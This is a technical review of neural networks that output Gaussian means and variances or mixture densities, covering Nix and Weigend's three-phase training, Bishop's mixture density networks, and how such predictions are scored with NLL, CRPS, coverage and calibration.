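# Neural networks that predict a mean and variance or a mixture of densities: training and reliability, from 1994 to 2026

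## What it means to predict a distribution, and how such predictions are scored

Regression is the prediction of a number from other information, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or tomorrow's wind speed from today's weather. A neural network for regression usually returns one number per input. It can instead return a probability distribution for the target (the quantity it has to predict), which gives the user a best guess and an idea of how far the true value may be from it. This distribution is the model's *predictive distribution* for that input.

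In 1994, Nix and Weigend gave a network two outputs, the mean and variance of a Gaussian (a bell curve). Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, used the outputs to describe a weighted mixture of several Gaussians, which can take almost any shape. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several mean-and-variance networks separately and averaged their predictive distributions. The main question about all these methods is whether their predicted uncertainty matches their errors on new data, both data like the training set and data unlike it.

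### What squared error leaves out

An ordinary regression network with weights $w$ computes a function $f(x;w)$ of the input $x$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error over $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$:

$$E(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;w)-y_i\big)^2$$

This looks like a rule with no probability in it, but Bishop derived it from a probabilistic assumption. Suppose that each target comes from a Gaussian whose centre depends on $x$ and whose variance $\sigma^2$ is the same for every input. The *likelihood* of the training set is then the product of the Gaussian densities at the observed targets, and maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make this product as large as possible. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

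$$-\ln L = n\ln\sigma+\tfrac{n}{2}\ln 2\pi+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;w)-y_i\big)^2$$

Only the last term contains the weights, and the factor $1/\sigma^2$ does not change which weights minimise it. Minimising squared error therefore gives the same network as maximising likelihood under a Gaussian with constant variance. With the weights fixed, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero shows that the mean of the squared errors is the variance that maximises the likelihood.

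With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\tfrac12\int\big(f(x;w)-\langle y\,|\,x\rangle\big)^2p(x)\,dx+\tfrac12\int \mathrm{Var}(y\,|\,x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $\langle y\,|\,x\rangle$ is the conditional mean, the average of all the targets that occur with input $x$, and $p(x)$ is the density of the inputs. The first part is zero when the network's output equals the conditional mean. The second part is the scatter of the targets around that mean, which does not depend on the weights. Minimizing squared error therefore gives a curve for the mean and, at most, one number for the average spread. As Bishop pointed out, the targets need not be Gaussian, but the method gives the same result for a Gaussian as for any other distribution with the same conditional mean and overall variance.

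### Noise uncertainty and model uncertainty

Suppose a commuter's drive to work takes 20 minutes, give or take one, when she leaves at five in the morning. When she leaves at eight, it averages 35 minutes and can easily be ten minutes longer or shorter. Noise whose size depends on the input, here the departure time, is called *heteroscedastic*, while *homoscedastic* noise has the same size for every input. A network trained with squared error on a log of these drives could get both averages right, but a single spread estimated from all its errors would be too wide for the drive at five and too narrow for the drive at eight.

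Recording a thousand more drives would not remove the scatter in journey times at eight o'clock. This scatter is *noise uncertainty*, which the literature calls aleatoric ("relating to chance"). If the driver has never set off at noon, the average journey time at that hour is also unknown. This is *model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge"), and a few weeks of noon departures would remove most of it.

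The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the example suggests. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, points out that measuring additional features can reduce noise that more data of the same kind cannot. If the driver also recorded rain and roadworks, part of the morning scatter would be predictable. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object more fundamentally that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They distinguish the spread in the data from a model's own estimate of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and warn that this estimate can be far off when data are finite. The warning applies to a network's variance output, which is an estimate of the noise and can be wrong just as the mean can.

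### The Gaussian negative log-likelihood

To let the spread vary, replace the constant $\sigma$ by a function of the input. Write $\mu(x)$ for the predicted mean and $r=y-\mu(x)$ for the error. Minus the logarithm of the Gaussian density at the observed target is then

$$\mathrm{NLL}=\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2(x)+\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}+\tfrac12\ln 2\pi$$

This is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL) for one example, and lower values are better. The last term is a constant, about 0.92, which many papers and the figures below omit.

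The first term rises with $\sigma$, so an unnecessarily wide prediction increases the loss even when the mean is exactly right. The second falls with $\sigma$, so a given error adds less to the loss when the network predicts a larger $\sigma$. For an error of $r=2$, the terms are 0 and 2 with $\sigma=1$, for a loss of 2.00. With $\sigma=2$ they are 0.69 and 0.50, for a loss of 1.19, and with $\sigma=4$ they are 1.39 and 0.125, for a loss of 1.51. The derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is $1/\sigma-r^2/\sigma^3$, which is zero at $\sigma=|r|$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error.

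If the errors at similar inputs have mean square $s^2$, their average loss is $\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2+s^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is lowest at $\sigma^2=s^2$. The network can therefore learn a variance without being given variances as training targets. But if it fits a training target exactly, then $r=0$ and the loss on that example falls without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, however large the errors on new data are.

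### Proper scoring rules

The NLL can also be used to score predictions on *held-out data*, meaning data that played no part in fitting the mean. Its suitability for this depends on whether it is a proper scoring rule. Let $S(F,y)$ be the penalty for predicting the distribution $F$ when the target turns out to be $y$, and suppose the target comes from a distribution $G$. The rule $S$ is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $G$, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a higher one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), better known in its 2007 journal version, is the standard treatment. It defines scores as rewards, but we reverse the signs so that lower is better throughout.

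Scoring a forecast by the density it gave to the outcome, without the logarithm, is improper and can reward overconfidence. Gneiting and Raftery tested this score on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead. Each forecast consisted of five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar, with a typical spread of only 2.13 millibars when the typical error of their average was 3.30, a ratio of 1.55. Gneiting and Raftery centred a Gaussian on the average of the five runs, multiplied the spread by a factor, and looked for the factor with the best score. The plain density was best at a factor of 0.05, which would make the already overconfident forecasts twenty times narrower. All four proper scores they tried were best at factors above 1, which would widen the forecasts.

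The *logarithmic score* is the NLL, $-\ln f(y)$, where $f$ is the predictive density. Its main rival is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares cumulative probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\big)^2dt=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|$$

Here $F(t)$ is the predicted probability of a value no greater than $t$, the indicator $\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed target, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the predictive distribution. The second form is easier to read. It is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, less an allowance for the forecast's own spread. The result is in the units of the target, and for a forecast of a single point it reduces to the absolute error. For a Gaussian it has a closed form, with $z=r/\sigma$ and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ the density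 and cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left(z\,\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right)$$

Both scores remain in everyday use; *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), for example, uses them for its regression tests. They differ most over a confident miss, as the same error of 2 shows when the table adds a much smaller $\sigma$:

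| Predicted $\sigma$ | NLL (without constant) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 197.70 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.33 |

At $\sigma=0.1$ the outcome lies twenty standard deviations from the mean. If $\sigma$ falls to 0.01, the NLL reaches almost 20,000, while the CRPS rises only slightly towards 2, the absolute error. A few such cases can dominate an average NLL. In the pressure forecasts, the five runs nearly coincided on some days, and the logarithmic score was best at a factor of 2.41, compared with 1.62 for the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery attributed this to the logarithmic score's "harsh penalty" for events that a forecast made improbable, and recommended the CRPS as less sensitive to extreme cases. That seems right when the extremes are recording errors, but the logarithmic score may be more useful when confident misses are what cause harm.

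Propriety only guarantees that the true distribution comes first in expectation, so proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared a Gaussian forecast with twice the true variance and one with half of it. If the true variance is 1, doubling it raises the expected logarithmic score by 0.097 and halving it by 0.153. The order is reversed for the CRPS, which rises by 0.020 with doubling and 0.014 with halving. The choice of score also affects rankings in practice. Among the leading teams in a collection of Covid-19 mortality forecasts, one came sixth by the logarithmic score and second by the CRPS.

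### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A score ranks forecasts but is little help in diagnosing what is wrong with them. Coverage, calibration and sharpness are more useful for that. *Coverage* is the share of new targets that fall inside their prediction intervals, compared with the intervals' stated probability. If 90% intervals contain only 75% of the targets, the model is overconfident. *Calibration* is the more general agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Sharpness* is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and depends only on the forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed that forecasters should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

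Their simulation shows why calibration is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean $\mu$ from a standard Gaussian and then an outcome from a Gaussian with that mean and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew $\mu$. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with a width of 3.29 against 4.65. The ideal forecaster also did better on both proper scores, where lower is better, with an average logarithmic score of 1.41 against 1.75 and an average CRPS of 0.56 against 0.78.

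Choosing the narrowest intervals among those with the right coverage can favour a worse forecast. Gneiting and Raftery show this with a simulated series in which the spread of each value depends on the one before. Intervals from the true distribution covered 95.01% of values with an average width of 4.00. Intervals designed to minimise average width covered 94.98% with an average width of 3.79, but they shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict. Coverage is averaged over all inputs, so good overall coverage can hide bad coverage for particular inputs. The *interval score*, a proper score that adds to the width a penalty proportional to the distance by which a target falls outside the interval, was 9.55 for the true intervals and 10.64 for the alternative (lower is better). *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also notes that passing a coverage test does not show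 that the model is correct.

### Why one score is not enough

The most common measure of a regression model is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average of $r^2$. It does not depend on the predicted variance, so multiplying every variance by a hundred would leave the RMSE unchanged.

The NLL does depend on the variance, but it also depends on the mean, so a better NLL does not show which of the two improved. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) gives the example of Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network. When Gal and Ghahramani introduced the method, it matched or beat two rivals on likelihood on all ten test datasets. It also had the lower RMSE on nine of them, so the gain in likelihood might have come entirely from better means.

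NLL and RMSE can also rank two models in opposite orders. In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) fitted two straight-line models to 100,000 simulated points whose noise had heavier tails than a Gaussian. One model had the right form for the mean but the wrong shape for the noise. The other had the right noise, but a fixed offset made its mean wrong. The model with the wrong mean had the better NLL (1.389 against 1.420) and the worse RMSE (1.025 against 1.000). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' results for neural networks on the Energy benchmark show the same pattern. Their ensembles had a better NLL than Monte Carlo dropout (1.38 against 1.99) but a worse RMSE (2.09 against 1.66). Deshpande and colleagues conclude that researchers should state what they want from a model and choose the score accordingly.

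Calibration metrics can disagree with proper scores about how reliable a model is. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) compared many calibration metrics and found that on one dataset the proper scores rated an ensemble highly reliable while a group of calibration metrics ranked it last. This is partly because the metrics test different things. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses two that complement each other. The first is the rank correlation between predicted variances and squared errors, which measures whether larger errors come with larger variances and does not change if every variance doubles. The second sorts the test points into bins by predicted variance and compares the average variance in each bin with the average squared error there. It detects variances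 of the wrong size, but a model that gave every input the same variance, equal to its overall mean squared error, could score very well without showing which predictions are less reliable.

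## 1994: Nix and Weigend's network for the mean and the variance

In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend (1994) added a variance output to an ordinary regression network and trained both outputs on the Gaussian NLL. They described the same method that year in a companion conference paper, with only a synthetic example.

The method assumes a shape for the distribution. Nix and Weigend worked out the Gaussian case, but any family of single-peaked distributions with a few parameters would work. They saw the assumption as a way to reduce the data needed, since learning the shape of a distribution at every input takes many more examples than learning its centre and width.

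### A separate hidden layer for the variance

The part of the network that predicts the mean is conventional. Its hidden units $h_j(x)$ each apply a tanh function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is linear:

$$\mu(x)=\sum_j w_j h_j(x)+b$$

The variance output has hidden units of its own, $g_k(x)$. These receive the original inputs and also the values of the mean's hidden units $h_j(x)$. The output is exponential, which keeps the variance positive whatever the weights are:

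$$\sigma^2(x)=\exp\Big(\sum_k v_k g_k(x)+\beta\Big)$$

Attaching both outputs to one hidden layer is simpler, and Bishop did this with all the outputs of his mixture networks, but Nix and Weigend wrote that it gave them inferior results. They printed no figures for the comparison. With a shared layer, the logarithm of the variance is a weighted sum of features that training has already shaped to fit the mean. If a commuter's average journey time depends only on the hour of departure, and its variance only on the weather, hidden units fitted to the average could ignore the weather. The variance output would then have no information about the weather unless it had another source.

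Two networks with no hidden units in common would be the right choice if the mean and the variance depended on the inputs in unrelated ways. Nix and Weigend judged that their two examples lay between these extremes, so they chose the mixed design. Later descriptions do not always match this design. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) describe the original as two subnetworks that share only the inputs. They also note that modern implementations typically just add a second output node to the existing network, which is the layout Nix and Weigend had found too restrictive.

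### The two gradients

For one example with error $r=y-\mu(x)$, the loss without its constant is $\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2+r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Its derivative with respect to the predicted mean is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu}=-\frac{r}{\sigma^2}$$

The weights $v_k$ act on the logarithm of the variance, $s=\ln\sigma^2$, so the derivative needed there is the one with respect to $s$. By the chain rule,

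$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{d\sigma^2}{ds}=\frac{\sigma^2-r^2}{2\sigma^4}\cdot\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2-r^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Gradient descent changes each weight by a small step against its derivative. With a learning rate $\eta$, the updates for the weights that feed the two outputs are

$$\Delta w_j=\eta\,\frac{r}{\sigma^2}\,h_j(x),\qquad \Delta v_k=\eta\,\frac{r^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}\,g_k(x)$$

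and backpropagation carries the same derivatives to the weights further down.

The update for the variance is zero when $\sigma^2=r^2$, so the squared error acts as the training target for the variance output. Nix and Weigend called this equivalent to training a separate network on the squared errors. The target is the same, but the step sizes differ. An ordinary squared-error loss on $\sigma^2$ would multiply $r^2-\sigma^2$ by $\sigma^2$, whereas the NLL divides it by $2\sigma^2$, so the largest squared errors have much less influence under the NLL.

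The update for the mean is the usual one for squared error, divided by the predicted variance. If two examples both have an error $r$ of 1, but predicted standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, the factors $r/\sigma^2$ are 4 and 0.25, so the first example moves the mean sixteen times as strongly. Nix and Weigend described this as a form of *weighted regression*. It raises the effective learning rate where the noise is low and reduces it where the noise is high, so that outliers from noisy regions do not spoil the fit where a good fit is possible.

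Classical statistics gives a reason to expect better means from such weights. If one instrument measures a length with a standard deviation of 1 mm and another with 3 mm, the plain average of the two readings has a variance of 2.5 mm², compared with 1 mm² for the better instrument alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 0.9 mm². Sluijterman and colleagues make the general argument with the Gauss–Markov theorem: in a linear model with known noise variances, weighting by their inverses gives the most precise of all linear unbiased estimates. A network, however, has to estimate the variances from errors that depend on its own predicted mean.

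### Why training everything at once gets stuck

Early in training, errors are a poor measure of noise because the predicted mean is still wrong almost everywhere. Nix and Weigend reported that the weighting often leads to poor local minima if it has much influence at this stage. Examples that happen to have small errors under the network's initial weights get a lower predicted variance, so they count more in the next updates. Other examples have large errors only because the network has not yet learned the function there. Their predicted variance rises, which shrinks the updates that would have corrected the mean, so they look like noisy data for the rest of training.

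Sluijterman and colleagues give a small example of the local minima. They take 100 points from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and another 100 from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. The NLL then has two minima, one with the mean near 2 and one with it near 5, whereas squared error has only one, at 3.5. At each NLL minimum, the model fits one group closely and gives the other a large variance. With the stated means and standard deviations, the average loss without its constant is about 0.70 at the first minimum and −0.10 at the second, with a peak of about 0.93 between them. Gradient descent that starts near 2 will therefore stay there, although the loss is much lower near 5.

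*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same self-reinforcing process in modern networks.

### Three phases and an exchange of halves

Nix and Weigend's remedy was to keep the variance out of the loss until the mean was reasonable. They divided training into three phases.

Phase I fits only the mean. The user randomly splits the data into two equal halves, A and B, and trains the network on A. The loss holds the variance constant, so this is ordinary squared-error training. After each pass through A, the user measures the squared error on B, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest error.

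Phase II adds the hidden layer and output for the variance, and freezes every weight from phase I. The new part learns to predict the squared errors of the frozen mean. This time, training uses B to fit the weights and A to determine when to stop. The offset $\beta$ starts at the logarithm of the mean squared error on B, so the first predicted variances are close to that error.

Phase III randomly splits the data again into halves A′ and B′, unfreezes all the weights and minimises the full NLL on A′, stopping when the NLL on B′ reaches its minimum. The weighting by $1/\sigma^2$ affects the mean for the first time in this phase. The predicted variances by then reflect the errors of a trained network, so they are a much better guide to the noise than at the start.

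Phase II swaps the two halves of the data to guard against overfitting. In phase I, the mean output was fitted to the targets in A, including some of their noise, so its errors on A are smaller than its errors on new data. A variance output trained on those errors would predict variances that are too small for new data. The errors on B have this problem to a much smaller degree, because B was used only to decide when to stop phase I, which fits the network to the data much less than training on the targets does.

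The difficulty was familiar from the Santa Fe time series competition, whose workshop Weigend had organised with Neil Gershenfeld. One of the competition's tasks was to continue a recording of a laser. Wan submitted the most accurate entry, which he described in *Time Series Prediction by Using a Connectionist Network with Internal Delay Lines* (Wan, 1994). He estimated error bars for the forecasts by averaging the squared errors of 150 forecasts that started inside the training data. He wrote that errors from outside the training set would have been preferable, but he had too little data. He misunderstood the scoring and submitted much smaller error bars than he had estimated, which worsened his average NLL from 1.51 to 3.5 even though the forecasts were the same.

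Phase III gives up part of this protection because it trains the mean and the variance on the same half. Only the stopping rule then limits overfitting, and a network large enough to fit every target in A′ could still shrink its variances there if training continued. Nix and Weigend knew that the variance could overfit as well as the mean, and suggested the usual countermeasures, such as pruning weights or making $\sigma^2(x)$ smoother. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) returned to phase II for large networks, fitting the variance on held-out data with the mean frozen.

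Nix and Weigend did not report what happens without the first two phases. Sluijterman and colleagues partly tested this almost thirty years later on standard benchmark datasets. They compared joint training from the start with training the mean alone first, using the same amount of regularisation for the mean and the variance. The initial phase cut the RMSE from 8.87 to 1.00 on the Yacht data and from 2.20 to 0.85 on the Energy data. It made little difference on several other datasets, presumably because joint training had not got stuck there. They also compared keeping the mean frozen while the variance trains with training both jointly, and neither was clearly better. The evidence for the initial phase is therefore much stronger than the evidence that weighted regression improves the mean afterwards. None of these runs tested the exchange of halves.

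### A synthetic problem with known noise

In their first experiment, Nix and Weigend generated data from a known mean and a known variance:

$$f(x)=\sin(3x)\sin(5x),\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{true}}(x)=0.02+0.25\,\big(1-\sin(5x)\big)^2$$

Nix and Weigend drew $x$ uniformly between 0 and $\pi/2$ and added Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise varied by a factor of about seven, from 0.14 to 1.01, so the ideal weights $1/\sigma^2$ differed by a factor of about fifty between the quietest and noisiest inputs. The network had ten hidden units for the mean and ten for the variance. They trained it on 1,000 points and evaluated it on 100,000 new ones.

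The table shows the results on the new points. The first column is the mean squared error divided by the overall variance of the targets. The NLL figures include the constant 0.92.

| Model | Relative squared error | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|
| After phase I (mean only) | 0.593 | 0.882 |
| After phase II (variance added) | 0.593 | 0.566 |
| After phase III (joint training) | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| True mean and variance | 0.563 | 0.441 |

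The true functions have a relative squared error of 0.563 because more than half of the variance in the targets is noise. Phase II could not change the mean, so its entire improvement in NLL, from 0.882 to 0.566, came from letting the variance depend on the input. Phase III brought the NLL to within 0.021 of the true model's NLL. Because the logarithmic score is strictly proper, a gap this small on 100,000 points means the predicted distributions were very close to the true ones on average.

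The predicted mean improved too. The part of the relative squared error that better predictions could remove fell from 0.030 to 0.007. Predictions became more accurate in the low-noise regions and slightly less accurate where the noise was high, as they should under weighted regression. But phase III introduced a new data split as well as the weighting, and some of the gain may have come from the split's additional examples, which had not been used to train the mean before. Nix and Weigend report no comparison in which squared-error training continued on the same new split.

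Coverage on the new points was also good. One predicted standard deviation either side of the mean contained 67.0% of the targets, and two contained 94.6%, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. Nix and Weigend also calculated the correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error. It was 0.548, close to the 0.584 obtained with the true standard deviation. Even the true standard deviation gives only the typical size of the errors at an input, so it can't predict the random size of each one.

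These results show that the procedure can recover a variance function from targets alone under favourable conditions. There was one input, the noise really was Gaussian, and the test points came from the same distribution as the training points.

### The laser series

The second experiment used the laser recording from the Santa Fe competition. Its first 1,000 readings give the intensity of an ammonia laser as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The intensity oscillates with growing amplitude, then the oscillations suddenly collapse and start to grow again. The task was to predict the next value from the previous 25.

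Nix and Weigend treated rounding to whole numbers as the only noise in the series. A rounding error is at most 0.5 and has about the same size everywhere, so there was almost no heteroscedastic noise to find. But the variance output learns from the errors the network makes, whatever their cause. At a given input the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\,\big|\,x\big]=\sigma^2_{\text{true}}(x)+\big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2$$

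where $f(x)$ is the true mean. The second term is the network's own misfit, and training on squared errors cannot separate it from the first. In the synthetic problem nearly all of the predicted variance was noise, while here nearly all of it had to be misfit. Nix and Weigend said so openly and used the variance output as a map of where the model was weak. They set a floor of 0.25, the square of the largest rounding error, under the squared errors that the variance output learned to predict.

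The network had 12 hidden units for the mean and 30 for the variance. Following another competitor, Nix and Weigend interpolated 31 additional values between each pair of neighbouring readings, which turned the 975 available examples into 31,200. They then evaluated the network on about 24,000 later readings:

| Measure | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error after phase I | 0.00125 | 0.0156 |
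| Relative squared error after phase III | 0.00132 | 0.0139 |
| Mean NLL after phase I | 1.941 | 7.213 |
| Mean NLL after phase II | 1.939 | 5.628 |
| Mean NLL after phase III | 1.725 | 5.564 |
| Correlation of predicted standard deviation with absolute error | 0.557 | 0.366 |
| Targets within one standard deviation | 69.4% | 63.1% |
| Targets within two standard deviations | 94.9% | 88.0% |

Coverage on the training data was almost exactly what would be expected for a Gaussian. On new data, 12.0% of the targets fell more than two standard deviations from the mean, against the 4.6% expected, so the network was overconfident. Coverage alone understates the problem. The average NLL rose from 1.725 in training to 5.564 on the new data. If the predicted variances were about as large on the new data as on the training data, this rise would mean that squared errors averaged nearly nine times the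 predicted variance. A minority of very large errors can raise the average this much while most targets remain inside their intervals.

The first row of the table shows that the overconfidence began in phase I. After that phase, the relative squared error was twelve times as high on new data as on the training data, so any variance learned from the training series was likely to be much too small. Exchanging the halves should have revealed some of this gap, but it probably did little here. Neighbouring examples share most of their 25 inputs, and interpolation added near copies between them. A random split of such data puts examples similar to almost every example in both halves. Errors on B would then be nearly as small as errors on A, and neither half would resemble a part of the recording that the network had not seen.

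The training series also contained few collapses, the behaviour that is hardest to predict. Smith (1993), in *Does a Meeting in Santa Fe Imply Chaos?*, pointed out that there were only two, and expected later ones to be difficult to forecast for that reason. It is hard to learn the mean after a collapse from two examples, and harder still to learn how wrong that mean is likely to be. In the continuation that Smith examined, the readings also tended to reach their ceiling of 255 around the collapses, which hid the true height of the peaks. Nix and Weigend attributed the poor match to non-Gaussian errors. The shortage of collapses is compatible with that explanation, since rare large misses are one way for errors to be non-Gaussian, but assuming a different distribution would not by itself have given the network more collapses to learn from.

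The variance output still helped identify which predictions to distrust. Making the variance depend on the input lowered the NLL on new data from 7.213 to 5.628, though it hardly changed the NLL on the training data. The predicted standard deviation ranged from 0.50 to 6.92 and was larger at high intensities, in rarely visited regions, and where the size of the oscillations changed suddenly. Smith had already mapped the average error of his forecasts by region and suggested using it to estimate the expected error. The network produced such a map as a smooth function of its inputs, without regions chosen beforehand. Nix and Weigend thought the map would help with forecasts several steps ahead, where each prediction becomes an input to the next, because a small predicted error is a reason to trust the steps that build on that prediction.

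Such a variance can only include misfit that shows up as errors on the training data. It can't reflect how wrong the mean might be at inputs unlike the training data, which is a large part of model uncertainty. Nix and Weigend came close to estimating this part. They noticed that the result could vary considerably with the random split of the data, and proposed training several networks on resampled data and averaging their means and variances. The average of the variances would still leave out the disagreement between the networks' means, which deep ensembles later added to the predictive variance.

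## 1994: Bishop's mixture density networks

Nix and Weigend's network predicts one bell curve for each input. Suppose that at some input the target is close to −1 half the time and close to 1 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The targets then have mean 0 and variance $0.1^2+1^2=1.01$. With unlimited data, the network would learn both exactly. Its predicted density would be highest at 0, at 0.40, but the true density there is about $8\times10^{-22}$, so targets near 0 practically never occur. The average NLL of this prediction, including the constant, is 1.42, compared with −0.19 for the true distribution.

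Such cases are common in *inverse problems*, which infer causes from effects. The angles of a robot arm's joints determine where its hand is, but two different sets of angles can put the hand in the same place. Bishop also gave the example of inferring the widths of spectral lines from a measured spectrum. If two lines lie at the same position, exchanging their widths leaves the spectrum unchanged. A network trained with squared error learns the average of the valid answers, which may not be valid.

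### The model

A mixture density network (MDN) replaces the single Gaussian with a weighted sum of $m$ Gaussians, called components:

$$p(y\,|\,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i(y\,|\,x),\qquad \phi_i(y\,|\,x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{c/2}\,\sigma_i(x)^c}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y-\mu_i(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i(x)^2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the number of target values predicted at once, for example two for a pair of joint angles. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the probability that the target comes from component $i$, $\mu_i$ is the component's centre, and $\sigma_i$ is its width. All three depend on the input.

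An ordinary network with linear outputs $z$ supplies these parameters. The weights must be positive and sum to one, so they go through the *softmax* function. The widths go through an exponential, like the variance in Nix and Weigend's network. The centres can take any value, so the network outputs them directly:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(z_i^{\alpha})}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(z_j^{\alpha})},\qquad \sigma_i=\exp(z_i^{\sigma}),\qquad \mu_{ik}=z_{ik}^{\mu}$$

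With $m$ components and $c$ target variables, each component needs $c$ outputs for its centre, one for its width and one for its weight, so the network has $(c+2)m$ outputs in total. For example, a network with three components and one target variable has nine outputs.

Each component has the same width in every direction and treats the $c$ target values as independent, but the mixture can still represent dependence between them. For instance, two components centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1) describe two targets that are high together or low together.

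The loss for one example is the NLL of the mixture:

$$E=-\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i(y\,|\,x)$$

With one component, this is the Gaussian NLL that Nix and Weigend used.

### Responsibilities and gradients

The logarithm of a sum looks awkward to differentiate, but the result is simple in terms of the *responsibilities*. The responsibility of component $i$ for an example is the probability, once the target is known, that the target came from that component. Bayes' theorem gives

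$$\gamma_i=\frac{\alpha_i\phi_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\phi_j}$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is the same probability before the target is known. Any parameter $\theta$ of component $i$'s centre or width enters the loss only through $\phi_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial\theta}=-\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j\alpha_j\phi_j}\,\frac{\partial\phi_i}{\partial\theta}=-\gamma_i\,\frac{\partial\ln\phi_i}{\partial\theta}$$

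This is the gradient for an ordinary Gaussian multiplied by the component's responsibility. For the weights, substituting the softmax splits the loss into $-\ln\sum_j e^{z_j^\alpha}\phi_j+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j^\alpha}$, whose derivative is the difference between two probabilities. The three gradients are

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i^{\alpha}}=\alpha_i-\gamma_i,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial z_{ik}^{\mu}}=\gamma_i\,\frac{\mu_{ik}-y_k}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial z_i^{\sigma}}=\gamma_i\left(c-\frac{\lVert y-\mu_i\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

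Gradient descent therefore raises a component's weight when the component's responsibility for the target exceeds that weight. It moves each centre towards the target, faster for components with a high responsibility or a small width. It widens a component when the squared distance from its centre to the target is larger than $c\,\sigma_i^2$, the value expected from its width, and narrows it otherwise.

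If two components have equal weights, centres at −1 and 1, and widths of 1, a target of 0.8 gives them responsibilities of 0.17 and 0.83. The centre gradients have sizes 0.30 and 0.17, so the distant component moves towards the target faster than the near one, because its larger error outweighs its lower responsibility. With widths of 0.5, the responsibilities are 0.002 and 0.998 and the centre gradients are 0.01 and 0.80, so the example has almost no effect on the distant component. Components specialise in different targets as they become narrower. Two components that start out identical receive identical gradients and never separate, so their starting values have to differ.

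The same quantities appear in *expectation maximisation*, the standard algorithm for fitting mixtures without a network, which alternates between computing the responsibilities and refitting each component to the data weighted by them. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, show that the gradient of the MDN loss equals the gradient of the refitting step with the responsibilities held fixed. Bishop derived a solution of matching form for unlimited data. For a single target, each weight at an input $x$ equals the average responsibility at $x$, each centre is the responsibility-weighted average of the targets, and each variance is the responsibility-weighted average of the targets' squared distances from the centre.

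### The same loss in mixtures of experts

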